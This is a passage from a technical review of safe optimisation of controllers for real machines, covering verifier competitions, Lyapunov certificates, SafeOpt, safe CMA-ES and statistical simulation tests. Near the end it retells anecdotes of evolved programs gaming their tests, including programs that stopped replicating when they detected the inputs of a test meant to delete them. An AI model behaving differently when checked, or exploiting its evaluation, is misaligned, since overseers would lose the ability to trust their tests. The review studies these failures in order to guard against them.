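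Undecided results are common on hard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60,000 checks on image classifiers by α,β-CROWN, the verifier that went on to win the competition. With 1,000 seconds for each check, it left about 5% undecided overall and 14% for one of the networks. The competition scores results much as a safety filter should, giving 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an undecided case, and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

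Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, because they are programs and can have bugs. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 cases and had one incorrect result. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, solved 2,637 and had 94 incorrect results, and an early prototype had 955. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs, but engineers should still check how reliable a verifier is before trusting it with a machine. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal that verifiers supply proofs a separate program could check.

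Engineers sometimes simplify a problem to make it easier to verify, and must then account for the error this introduces. One of the competition's tasks replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network. A proof about the network would need an added bound on the approximation error to cover the original equations. Another task builds on ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, which replaces a neural controller with a set of linear models plus an uncertainty margin. In that task, the verifier must confirm that the real network stays within the margin.

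Rounding is a smaller source of error. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues warn that when a case is very close to the boundary of a property, details of the computation can change the result from satisfied to violated. A candidate that satisfies its conditions by a clear margin avoids this problem.

### The size of systems that verifiers can handle

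The verification competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters and the 300-neuron networks of a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The classifier's size is a poor guide to the size of controller that can be certified, because its problems concern small changes to individual images, whereas a controller's safety certificate has to hold throughout the machine's operating region. The nine control tasks in the set of problems devoted to such certificates have two to six state variables.

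Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with other tools, limiting each run to one hour. The table shows some of the average times that successful runs took to find and prove a Lyapunov function. FOSSIL, an older tool, relies on a general solver for nonlinear inequalities.

| System | State variables | Neural controller | Hyperlyve | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 neurons | 11 s | 703 s |
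| Lorenz equations | 3 | none | 43 s | over 1 hour |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 neurons | 3,194 s | over 1 hour |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | none | 77 s | over 1 hour |

The proof for the arm took about 40 times as long as the one for the epidemic model, even though the arm has fewer than half as many state variables. Its equations of motion are more complicated, and the proof has to include its controller. The proof also covers only joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the resting position. At this rate, checking the 320 candidates from a ten-parameter CMA-ES run would take about 12 days if they were checked one after another.

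Other recent work is on a similar scale. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. The controller works from a larger set of starting states than the proof covers, so a filter that relied on the proof would refuse some safe trials. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows for bounded disturbances and tests its method on six simulated systems. It notes that the computation required for branch and bound grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually make verification intractable. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive by design, so the verifier does not have to check positivity separately, but it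 leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

### Evolving controllers together with their proofs

Finding a suitable function V can be harder than checking it. Yarbrough and colleagues point out that no universal method exists for finding one for nonlinear systems. Failing to find a function does not show that a controller is unstable, because the engineers may have searched among the wrong kind of functions. For example, the system x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂ (where the primes now mean rates of change) always settles at zero, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for all of its states. *SLyM* (2026) has a language model propose the form of the function and a numerical optimizer find the coefficients. Evolutionary search can also look for the function and can change the controller at the same time.

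Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, did this for tasks in which a machine has to reach a goal without leaving a safe region. Their certificate is a function V that combines a Lyapunov function with a barrier. V must be zero or negative at every starting state and positive everywhere on the edge of the safe region. Wherever V is zero or negative outside the goal, it must fall at some minimum rate. The machine then cannot reach the edge, because V would have to rise above zero. It also cannot stay away from the goal forever, because V cannot keep falling without limit inside a bounded region.

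Genetic programming is a form of evolutionary search that evolves whole formulas, which it stores as trees of simple building blocks. Mutation replaces a branch of a tree with a new random one, and crossover swaps branches between trees. In Verdier and Mazo's method, each individual is a pair of formulas, one for the controller and one for V. Each generation goes through these steps:

1. A variant of CMA-ES adjusts the constants in every pair so that the conditions hold on a sample of states.
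2. If a pair satisfies the conditions on the whole sample, a solver named dReal tries to prove them for all states.
3. If the proof fails, the program adds counterexamples from dReal to the sample.
4. The program selects parents by fitness and breeds the next generation.

Half of the fitness comes from the sample and half from the proofs, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only when dReal has proved every condition. To prove a condition, dReal must show that no state violates it. If it cannot, it reports that a violation exists once the inequalities are loosened by a small amount δ, which may mean a real violation or only a near miss. Verdier and Mazo treat both as failures. They also require candidates to satisfy the sampled conditions with some margin, which helps good ones avoid near misses.

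For a pendulum on a cart, the method took an average of 12 seconds over ten runs to find a controller and its certificate. With a bounded disturbance added to the model, it took 24 seconds. These runs fixed the form of both formulas in advance, so the search used only CMA-ES. Modelling the controller as a digital one, which reads its sensors at intervals, raised the average to 179 seconds. For a digital controller on a system with three continuous state variables, dReal exceeded its 20-second limit on every individual in a generation. The search stopped because it had neither proofs nor counterexamples to work with.

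Evolving the formulas themselves was slower and less reliable. On a voltage converter, three of ten runs succeeded, each after more than 100 generations. On a three-variable steering problem, seven of ten succeeded, after about 20 minutes on average. Verdier and Mazo stress that the method may fail to find a solution even when one exists, and recommend combining it with expert knowledge of the system.

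Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, apply the idea to models of spacecraft. In their docking problem, a candidate consists of a matrix of control gains and a matrix P that defines V(z) = zᵀPz, where z contains the spacecraft's position and velocity relative to the target. The program checks each candidate in exact fractions, which takes milliseconds and avoids rounding errors. It has to show that V shrinks by at least a factor ρ at every step, and that the spacecraft obeys a speed limit that gets stricter near the target. It also calculates a guaranteed docking time, the smallest N for which

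ρᴺc ≤ αr²

Here c is the largest value of V over the planned starting states, r is the docking tolerance, and α is a number such that V(z) ≥ α‖z‖² for all z. After N steps V is at most ρᴺc, so z must be within the tolerance. The search tries to minimize N, so it improves what the engineers can prove rather than what they observe in a simulation.

Most candidates came from random mutation, and language models proposed about one in eight. Over 20 runs, the median guaranteed time was 38 steps with the best language model, against 52 for a standard method from control theory. A non-evolutionary optimizer that also chose its certificates to minimize the guaranteed time reached 40 steps, so much of the gain seems to come from choosing better certificates. On a harder problem, controlling a spacecraft's orientation, the aim was to certify recovery from the largest possible pointing error. Starting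 from a deliberately weak population, CMA-ES reached a median of 105 degrees, while a hand-tuned controller was certified for 127 degrees.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the proofs have to be part of the search. They ran the docking search with the same objective and mutations, with and without a rule that retains certified candidates. Every run with the rule produced new certified designs, while no run without it did. When the researchers looked for certificates after the runs without the rule, they found them for only 2 of the 9,399 controllers. This suggests that a filter in front of a real machine may refuse almost everything the search proposes if selection ignores the certificates.

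In the studies by Verdier and Mazo and by Jain and colleagues, the search worked on equations and returned a finished design. Neither study used its proofs to screen trials on hardware. Engineers searching on the machine could test only controllers that have such a proof, and measure their fitness from performance on the machine. They would then depend on the model only for safety, but that dependence can be hard to see. For example, Jain and colleagues prove that a pursuing spacecraft gets close to a target whatever manoeuvres the target makes, provided the target's thrust stays below a stated limit. The model puts no limit on the pursuer's thrust, so the proof does not cover a pursuer whose engine reaches full power.

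The result also depends on how the model calculates motion within each time step. Jain and colleagues used the Euler method, which treats velocity as constant during each one-second step. When they instead held only the thrust constant and calculated the motion exactly, the ranking of their best pursuit designs changed. An optimizer that uses certified values may therefore favour designs that suit an approximation in the model. Since the exact checks take milliseconds, engineers could repeat them with a second model before each trial and reject any candidate that fails under either model.

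## Certificates inferred from earlier trials

Engineers who have no usable model of a machine can still use the results of its earlier trials. Each trial measures the safety of one controller, and a filter can use these measurements to screen similar candidates. How much the engineers can infer from the measurements depends on how quickly they assume safety changes from one controller to another.

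### Violation avoidance

Kaji, Ikeda and Kita (2009), in *Avoidance of constraint violation for experiment-based evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, dealt with evolutionary searches on real equipment that is hard to simulate. Their method is violation avoidance, the rule that rejects a candidate if the closest controller already tried was unsafe. The program then draws another candidate, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The distance is weighted:

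d(x_new, x_old) = ‖x_new − x_old‖ / w(x_old)

The weight w(x_old) is w_safe if the old controller was safe and w_unsafe if it was not. For example, a machine whose controller has a single gain might have run safely with a gain of 0 and unsafely with a gain of 10. With equal weights, the program accepts every gain between 0 and 5. Halving w_safe doubles the weighted distance to the safe controller and lowers the limit to 3.3, while doubling w_safe raises it to 6.7.

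None of these limits depends on the gain at which the machine becomes unstable. All three settings accept unsafe gains if that point is 2 and refuse safe ones if it is 9. The weights make the filter stricter or looser, but choosing them well requires knowing where the machine becomes unstable, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

The rule also rejects no candidates until a controller has proved unsafe in a trial, because until then the nearest controller tried is always safe. With a safety budget of zero, the run has already failed by that point. Engineers can avoid this by starting the record with some controllers they know to be unsafe, if they have any.

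Violation avoidance uses only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so it treats a drone that cleared the wall by 21 cm the same as one that cleared it by 50 cm. This discards information, but it lets the method work even when an unsafe trial gives no reading, as with the dead capsules. The method also works with any evolutionary algorithm. It has no way to handle noise, so for their comparison of methods, Kim and colleagues added simple averaging of the readings from any controller that the machine runs more than once.

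More elaborate classifiers can replace the nearest-neighbour rule. Kim and colleagues describe one called Safe Active Learning, which also uses a noisy warning signal from safe trials that came close to the limit. It allows for some failures and assumes an upper limit on their expected number. Two other methods in their survey estimate the probability that a candidate will fail, but they are meant to prevent simulation crashes, which waste only time.

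### Gaussian processes

A filter that uses the size of each safety margin needs a model of the safety function. Most methods in the survey by Kim and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the function at untried controllers and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Engineers choose a covariance function k(x, x′), which states how closely the values at two controllers are related. It usually decreases with the distance between them. After some trials, the prediction μ and its standard deviation σ at a controller x are

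μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

Here y lists the readings, each minus the model's prediction before any trials. K contains the covariances among the tried controllers, k(x) contains those between x and each tried controller, and λ is the noise variance.

After one noiseless trial, these formulas simplify. The predicted value is ρ times the reading, where ρ is the correlation between the tried controller and the new one, and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²) times its original size. Suppose a drone must stay at least 20 cm from a wall, and its margin is its distance from the wall minus 20 cm. Before the first trial, the model predicts a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The first controller then achieves a margin of 30 cm. For a new controller with a correlation of 0.9, the model now predicts a margin of 27 cm with a standard deviation of 8.7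 cm. For one with a correlation of 0.8, the prediction is 24 cm with a standard deviation of 12 cm.

A cautious filter uses a lower confidence bound, ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x), and accepts a controller if this bound is above the threshold. If β is 2, the bound is 9.6 cm for the controller with a correlation of 0.9 and 0 for the one with 0.8, so the filter accepts only controllers with correlations above 0.8. With the common bell-shaped covariance function, these are the controllers within 0.67 length scales of the tested controller, where the length scale is the distance over which the engineers expect the function to change noticeably. Raising β to 3 reduces the distance to 0.47 length scales.

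### How SafeOpt works

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a form of Bayesian optimization that combines these bounds with a known Lipschitz constant L. In its original version, one function serves as both the score and the measure of safety. The program starts from safe seeds and repeats the following steps, which Kim and colleagues set out in detail:

1. It calculates a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) for every controller on a grid. If a new bound is looser than the old one, it keeps the old one.
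2. It adds a controller x to the safe set if some x′ already in the set satisfies ℓ(x′) − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold.
3. It identifies the maximizers, the safe controllers that could still turn out to be the best. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
4. It identifies the expanders, the safe controllers that could enlarge the safe set. For an expander x, at least one controller outside the set would qualify if a trial of x gave a reading of u(x).
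5. Among the maximizers and expanders, it runs the controller with the widest interval between its two bounds.

Suppose the score is clearance from the wall, the threshold is 20 cm and L is 10 cm per unit of distance. The safe set contains three controllers: A, with a clearance of 40 to 50 cm, B, with 30 to 45 cm, and C, with 22 to 38 cm. A and B are maximizers. C cannot be the best, because its upper bound is below A's lower bound. But C certifies only controllers within 0.2 units, and a reading of 38 cm would extend this to 1.8 units. If an uncertified controller lies between those two distances, C is an expander. C also has the widest interval, so SafeOpt runs it next. A simpler variant, Safe-UCB, always runs the safe controller with the highest upper bound, which here is A.

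In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues presented two variants. One of them, SafeOpt-MC, handles several safety functions by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each and accepting only controllers that pass every test. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the method for tuning a wireless network, where exploring may mean trying an area with poorer coverage.

The other variant, modified SafeOpt, does not need L. It accepts a controller if ℓ(x) ≥ h, the test used in the example with one drone trial. To find expanders, the program adds an imaginary noiseless reading of u(x) to the model and checks whether the safe set grows. The modified version relies entirely on the Gaussian process, whose covariance function alone limits how far the safe set can extend from a controller. In the original version, L also limits this distance.

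Calculating bounds on a grid becomes impractical with many parameters. With fifty values per parameter, two parameters give 2,500 controllers and ten give about 10¹⁷. A variant called swarm-based SafeOpt searches for useful controllers with moving groups of points instead of a grid. An evolutionary search could also avoid the grid because it needs to check only the candidates it draws, discarding any that fail the test ℓ(x) ≥ h.

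Another algorithm, GoOSE (2019), can be added to a search method that has no safety mechanism. If the search method proposes a controller that is not yet certified but could still be safe, GoOSE runs expanders in extra trials until it can certify the proposal, whereas an ordinary filter would discard it. If GoOSE cannot certify the controller, the search method proposes another. Kim and colleagues describe GoOSE as an addition to reinforcement learning or Bayesian optimization, but it could also take its proposals from an evolutionary algorithm.

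### The assumptions behind the guarantee

SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies between the bounds for every controller and after every trial. The engineers choose δ, for example 1%, and do not have to divide this risk among the trials because the guarantee covers all of them at once. "Safe" here means that the true value f(x) is at least h. A noisy reading of a safe controller can still fall below h, and such readings also count as unsafe under the definition of Kim and colleagues.

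For the guarantee to hold, the engineers must know a safe seed, the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. They must also choose a large enough β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review several formulas for β. When λ is at most 1, one of them is

β = ‖f‖ₖ + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

R describes how large the noise tends to be. ‖f‖ₖ is the norm of the function in its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that can be built from the covariance function k. The norm is large if the function takes values far from the model's expected values, or if it changes more abruptly than k suggests. The exact norm is unknown, so engineers have to use an upper bound.

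The norm can be very large if safety drops suddenly. Suppose the function falls from one standard deviation above the model's initial expectation to one below it between two controllers. For the drone, the margin would fall from 20 cm to −20 cm. If the two controllers have a correlation of ρ, the norm must be at least √(2/(1 − ρ)). This is about 2 if they are 1.2 length scales apart (ρ ≈ 0.5) and about 10 if they are only 0.2 length scales apart (ρ ≈ 0.98).

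Trials can prove a lower limit on the norm. For example, the drone's first margin of 30 cm, which is 1.5 standard deviations, shows that its norm is at least 1.5. But no number of trials can prove an upper limit, just as none can prove that a Lipschitz constant is large enough.

### Do SafeOpt's bounds hold in practice?

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that SafeOpt's guarantee has not applied to its actual uses. As far as they know, every implementation has replaced the justified value of β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2. In numerical experiments, they found that such constants can lead to significant violations of the bounds even in fairly easy settings.

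Without noise, the formula reduces to β = ‖f‖ₖ, so setting β = 2 means assuming that the norm is at most 2. If the drone's norm is 3, some controllers accepted after its first trial may be unsafe.

Using the correct formula can make the filter very cautious. Suppose the noise is a tenth of the model's initial standard deviation, δ is 1% and the machine has completed ten trials. The second term of the formula is then about 4.0 if all ten trials ran the same controller, and about 7.4 if the controllers were too different for their results to be correlated. The norm is added to this term. With a β of 8, the drone's first trial would certify only controllers within 0.19 length scales. Fiedler and colleagues note that some of the older formulas can prevent exploration completely. They also report that newer ones often give intervals not much larger than common rules of thumb, so how much caution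 the correct formula adds depends on the problem.

They built the newer formula into a version of SafeOpt called Real-β-SafeOpt. In their experiments it stayed safe when they gave it a valid limit on the norm, but an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. They consider the need for a valid limit the more serious difficulty, because they know of no way to derive one from the knowledge engineers usually have.

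If engineers chose β = 2 because it worked before, their evidence that a trial is safe is experience with other machines, and they cannot use the theorem to claim a failure probability of 1%. Earlier experiments with SafeOpt may still have been safe, because a rule of thumb can work well on a particular machine, and the violations that Fiedler and colleagues found were in numerical experiments.

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), does not use the Gaussian process to judge safety. It requires a known L and a known limit E on the size of the noise. A reading y at a tried controller x₀ then proves that

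f(x) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x₀)

In the earlier Lipschitz example, where the drone's first trial measured 50 cm of clearance, the bound with an E of 5 cm certifies every controller within 2.5 units instead of three. The Gaussian process still helps choose among these controllers, so engineers can adjust β to speed up the search without affecting safety. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB uses the same test without a grid and can handle a moderately large number of parameters. Both versions require noise that never exceeds E. Normally distributed noise has no such limit, and one gust stronger than the engineers allowed for can invalidate the proof.

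*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that engineers do not know L or the noise limit either, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. This is true if both must be estimated from trial data, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that engineers may be able to derive L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. For example, they can ask how many centimetres of clearance a drone could lose if a gain changes by 0.1. The norm has no such direct physical meaning, and its value depends on the covariance function they chose. LoSBO's assumption is therefore easier for engineers to examine, though it may still be wrong.

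Other successors of SafeOpt estimate the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) drops the assumption of a known limit and estimates the norm from the trials, while still assuming that the function belongs to the space defined by k. An estimate that is too low may lead to unsafe trials, and one that is too high makes the search overly cautious. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting search is safe, instead of giving guarantees only for the estimate. Trials alone give only a lower bound on the norm, so any such proof needs a further assumption about how the untried part of the function resembles the tried part.

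Researchers who test these algorithms on known functions can avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues set β to 2 for their comparison of methods and took L from the steepest slope on the grid. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* gave SafeOpt a value of L calculated from slopes across the whole search space. On a real machine, measuring those slopes would require running the unsafe controllers too.

### Safe CMA-ES

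Safe CMA-ES, the algorithm in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* that estimates L from recent trials, brings a similar safe set into evolutionary search. Low readings are safe in this method, so a controller x is safe if s(x) ≤ h. The reading might be a robot arm's vibration in millimetres, with a limit of 5 mm. Each generation goes through these steps:

1. The program rescales the distances between controllers to match the current search distribution.
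2. It calculates a safe radius around each safe controller from the recent trials.
3. It draws candidates in the usual way and moves any that lie outside every safe radius back to the edge of one.
4. The machine runs the candidates, and CMA-ES updates its centre m, step size σ and covariance matrix C.
5. The program fits a Gaussian process to the recent trials and estimates L for the next generation.

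The rescaling z = C^(−1/2)(x − m)/σ turns the stretched cloud of candidates into a round one with a spread of 1. Suppose one unit of parameter a adds 10 mm of vibration and one unit of parameter b adds 1 mm. In the original parameters, L is about 10, so a controller with a margin of 3 mm has a safe radius of only 0.3 in every direction, although b could safely change by 3 on its own. Once CMA-ES has learned to vary a by about 0.1 and b by about 1, each of these changes counts as one rescaled unit. L falls to about 1.4 and the radius rises to 2.1, which allows a change of 0.21 in a or 2.1 in b and gives the safe region about five times the area. If CMA-ES has learned an unsuitable shape, the rescaling can make the region smaller.

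The safe radius around a controller is

δ(x) = (h − s(x)) / L

If the vibration is 2 mm, the limit is 5 mm and L is 3, the radius is (5 − 2)/3 = 1. A controller with a vibration of 4.7 mm has a radius of 0.1. If there are several safety functions, the program uses the smallest radius. The safe region is the union of the areas around all safe controllers from the last five generations.

If a candidate lies outside this region, the program finds the safe controller whose area is closest and moves the candidate straight towards that controller, stopping exactly at the edge of the area. For example, a candidate 4 units away from a controller with a radius of 1 moves three-quarters of the way to it. CMA-ES then learns from the moved candidate and its score. Because the certificate leaves no margin at the edge, even a small error in L can matter.

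### How safe CMA-ES estimates L

The program estimates L as the steepest slope of the Gaussian process's mean within three rescaled units of the centre along each axis. It first computes the slope at random points, then runs a standard optimization method from the steepest of them to look for a steeper slope. The Gaussian process has no noise term, so its mean passes through every reading. If the program finds the steepest slope, L is therefore at least as large as the steepest change between any two recent trials in this area.

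But L can still be too small. Suppose the recent trials all lie between 0 and 1 on a single rescaled parameter, and the vibration rises evenly from 2 to 3 mm. The program estimates L at about 1. The last controller has a margin of 2 mm, so the filter accepts candidates with parameter values up to 3. If the arm starts to resonate at 2.5 and the vibration jumps to 9 mm, the filter will accept an unsafe candidate. The trials contained no sign of the resonance, and the Gaussian process has a long length scale, which favors gradual change. The length scale is eight times the number of parameters, or 80 rescaled units for a ten-parameter controller.

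Two corrections raise the estimate. One multiplies L by 10^(1/N), where N is the number of trials available, including the safe seeds. It applies while the program has fewer trials than five full generations would supply. The factor is 1.26 with ten trials and 1.06 with 40.

The other correction applies after unsafe trials. If a fraction ν of a generation was unsafe, the program multiplies its correction factor by 10^ν, so two unsafe trials out of ten raise L by a factor of 1.58. The factor decreases after each generation without an unsafe trial. With ten parameters, it is back to 1 after two safe generations, even though the dangerous region has not moved. This correction can only help engineers who can tolerate an unsafe trial, because it starts after the first one.

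To protect the start of the search, the program starts CMA-ES at the best-scoring safe seed and reduces the step size so that about 90% of the candidates fall within the seed's safe radius. For ten parameters and a radius of 1, it divides the step size by four. By default, the first value of L must also be at least 100. Because L depends on the units of the safety reading, the protection this minimum gives the same machine changes with the units. A margin of 30 cm gives a radius of at most 0.3 if the program works in centimetres, but at most 0.003 if it works in metres.

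In simulations the algorithm made few or no unsafe trials on most benchmark functions, but engineers cannot use these results to set a limit on the risk for a new machine. If they can justify a value of L for the original parameters, they could use it in place of the estimate and measure distances without rescaling. With noiseless readings, the filter would then accept only provably safe controllers, though the safe region would often be smaller.

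Safe CMA-ES treats every reading as exact, so noise can cause errors in both directions. If a controller's true vibration is 4.8 mm but the sensor shows 4.4 mm, the safe radius computed with L = 3 is 0.2 instead of 0.07, and the filter may accept an unsafe candidate. If two controllers 0.1 units apart differ by 0.4 mm only because of noise, the Gaussian process fits this difference as a slope of 4. The algorithm may then overestimate L and reject safe candidates.

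The method also assumes that a Lipschitz constant L exists. If a legged robot's foot just clears a step with one controller and catches on it with a slightly different one, the safety reading may jump, and then no finite L is large enough. The paper leaves such jumps to future work. The method further assumes that unsafe trials still return a score, which a capsule that has stopped working would not.

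### A successor for binary designs

*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to designs made of bits, such as a controller with a set of on/off switches. The distance between two designs is the number of bits in which they differ, and L limits how much the safety reading can change when one bit flips. Here, a design is safe if its reading is 0 or higher. If L is 2, a design with a reading of 6 therefore certifies every design up to three flips away. If a candidate is too far from every safe design, the program flips some of the candidate's bits to match the nearest safe design.

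To estimate L, the program fits a model to all the trials so far, draws 100 designs from the current search distribution and uses the model to predict the effect of flipping each of their bits. It takes the largest predicted change as L, multiplied by up to 10 while it has little data. The model is a sum of simple functions, each of which depends on the combined state of a few bits. In the tests with 50 bits, each function depended on only one bit, so the model could not represent two switches that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The model for 10 and 25 bits could represent such pairs, but not an effect that requires three switches.

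Another change weakens the certificate directly. A binary design cannot change by less than one bit, so if L is larger than every available margin, no neighbour of a safe design can be certified and the search may stop. To prevent this, the program lowers L to the largest margin among the recent safe designs. For example, if that margin is 4 and the estimate of L is 6, the program lowers L to 4. The search can then flip one bit of that design, even though the original estimate implies that a flip could lower the reading by 6 and make the design unsafe. For an irreplaceable machine, engineers would have to remove this rule and accept that the search may stop.

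Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that L may be too low, in which case the safe region may contain unsafe designs. As an additional safeguard, they rank every safe design above every unsafe one, whatever their scores. This steers later generations away from unsafe designs, but only after the machine has run one. Like safe CMA-ES, the method assumes that readings are noiseless and available even after an unsafe trial.

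## Certificates based on simulation and statistical tests

Some machines have good simulators but equations too complicated for a proof of safety. Engineers can run a candidate in the simulator many times, with different gusts, payloads and starting positions, and test it on the machine only if it passes. A simulated crash wastes only computing time, so this filter does not need a safe seed or a Lipschitz constant. Its certificate is a statistical upper bound on how often the candidate fails in the simulator.

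### How many runs a candidate needs

Suppose a candidate fails in a fraction p of simulated runs. The probability that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that p is below 1%, engineers need enough runs that a candidate with a failure rate of 1% would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The candidate must therefore complete 299 runs without a failure to show that p is below 1%, or 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Engineers can also tolerate one failure, which raises the number for the 1% limit to 473, but they must decide this beforehand. If they give every failed candidate a second chance with 299 new runs, a candidate with a failure rate of 1% passes almost 10% of the time.

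A search needs a stricter test because it proposes many candidates. If 1,000 candidates all fail 1% of the time, about 50 of them will pass 299 runs by luck. To be 95% confident that no candidate this bad gets through, engineers can divide the 5% among the 1,000 tests, just as they can divide a risk among trials:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05/1,000, so n ≥ 985.4

Each candidate now needs 986 runs. That is only 3.3 times as many as before, because every extra run multiplies the chance of a lucky pass by 0.99. Bad candidates use few of these runs because the program can stop at the first failure.

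The stricter test also rejects more good candidates. A candidate that fails in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the limit, passes a 299-run test 74% of the time but a 986-run test only 37% of the time. Even a 1% risk per trial is high for a machine that has to survive the whole search. Showing jointly that 1,000 candidates each fail less than once in 20,000 runs takes about 198,000 runs per candidate.

The calculation for 1,000 candidates assumes that each one gets new random conditions. Engineers may prefer to test all candidates with the same gusts and payloads so that their scores are comparable. Selection then favours controllers that suit those conditions, and their children inherit the advantage. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 is no longer enough, because earlier results on the same conditions influenced which candidates the search proposed.

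The division does work with reused data if the engineers fix the list of candidates in advance. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example from language models, where a program generates N answers and keeps the best. The method chooses N from a fixed list, and picks a value other than 1 only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement. Its bounds hold for the whole list at once, because it chooses from the same candidates it evaluates. An evolutionary search has no such list, since each generation depends on the results of the last.

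### What more runs cannot fix

The bound covers only the conditions that the simulator models. If the simulator leaves out motor heating, running it more times will not expose failures caused by heating. Lehman warns that a simulation may not reveal safety-critical edge cases that a controller later meets in reality. In evolutionary robotics, the range of conditions is often very narrow. Pinville, Koos and colleagues note in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that researchers assess controllers in only one or a few environments, so good performance elsewhere is not guaranteed.

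A fault that affects few controllers can still affect nearly all the ones a search selects. Suppose ten of 10,000 candidates get perfect scores because of an error in the simulator. A candidate picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of them, but they take the top ten places.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes such a case from 1997. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Zero force meant no stress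 on the aircraft or the pilot, so the software received a perfect score. A safety test that relied on the same recorded force could have passed this software, however many runs it included.

In another case from the collection, programs evolved to pass a test meant to remove them. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the self-replicating computer programs he was studying from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped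 up their replication. A program that performed them half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent during normal operation.

A search on hardware with a simulated safety test has the same structure. Each candidate has to pass the simulation, but its score comes from the machine. If the simulated sensors have no noise and the real ones do, a controller that moves gently without noise but violently with it can pass the test and still score well. If such a controller appears by chance, selection keeps it. The anecdotes show that evolution can exploit tests in this way, but not how often it does.

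Selection also favours candidates that passed their tests by luck, even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose 1,000 candidates each have a 10% chance of failing in any run, and each gets 20 runs. About 122 will have no failures. An engineer who picks one of these and relies on the same 20 runs will estimate its failure rate at zero, but another 20 runs would produce two failures on average.

### A separate test after the search

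Engineers can remove the effect of luck by using one part of the data to find a single candidate and the other part only to test it. Because there is only one test, 299 simulated runs are enough to apply the 1% limit at 95% confidence, however many candidates the search considered.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) combines such a test with CMA-ES, using recorded trials of existing controllers. CMA-ES uses a fifth of the trials to search for the controller with the best predicted performance among those expected to pass the test. The program then uses the other four-fifths to calculate a lower confidence bound on this controller's average score. If the bound is below a baseline the user chose, the program returns "No Solution Found" and the existing controller stays in use.

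The candidate does not have to run before the test. The program uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded trials that the candidate would have been more likely to produce:

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a controller chooses action aₜ in state sₜ, so the method requires controllers that choose their actions partly at random. Suppose the old controller chose each action in a ten-step trial with probability 0.5, and the candidate would choose the same actions, each with probability 0.8. The trial's weight is then 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. A few trials with such large weights can dominate the average, so a reliable bound may need a lot of data.

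If the candidate takes actions that the old controller never took, the recorded trials contain no information about their results. When scores cannot be negative, importance sampling then underestimates the candidate's average score, which is a cautious error. But it would also underestimate the probability of a failure, so engineers who adapt the method to safety should estimate the probability of a safe trial instead.

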